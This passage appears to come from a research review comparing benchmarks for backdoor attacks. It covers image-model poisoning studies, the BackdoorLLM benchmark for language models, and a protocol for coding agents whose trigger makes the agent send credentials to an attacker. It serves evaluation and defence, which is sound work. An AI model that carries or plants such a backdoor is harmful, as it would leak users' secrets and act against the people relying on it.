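Published attacks are hard to compare because researchers choose their own settings. Abad and colleagues' survey of image backdoors found experiments that poisoned from 0.5% to 50% of the training data, with triggers ranging from a single pixel to a quarter of the image. Their own tests compare several attacks under the same settings, but they let the attacker poison the student's data, so they don't measure whether a backdoor survives transfer.

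*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks dedicated to backdoors in language models. The benchmark covers attacks that poison the data, alter the weights, steer a model's internal activations or exploit its written reasoning, and researchers have used it on a range of models. A common set of attacks makes it easier to compare how well they work when a model is released. To measure persistence, a benchmark would also have to standardise what users do to the model afterwards.

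Zhan and colleagues' protocol for coding agents comes closer to this. They give every model the same 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They measure the response to 100 triggered inputs, with the trigger in two kinds of position, and to 100 matching clean inputs. They score ordinary ability on 300 software tasks. The attacker's data and the user's data share no tasks. A clean-teacher control matters less here, because an untampered agent is very unlikely to send credentials to the attacker's particular address by accident. But the protocol covers only one malicious command and one agent framework, and results from 100 inputs have wide margins of error.

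Clean-teacher controls need not add much training to such a benchmark, because many attacks can share them. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models but needed only 60 clean ones to cover every combination of dataset and architecture five times. If a benchmark published its clean students, anyone proposing a new attack could test their trigger on those students without training new clean ones.
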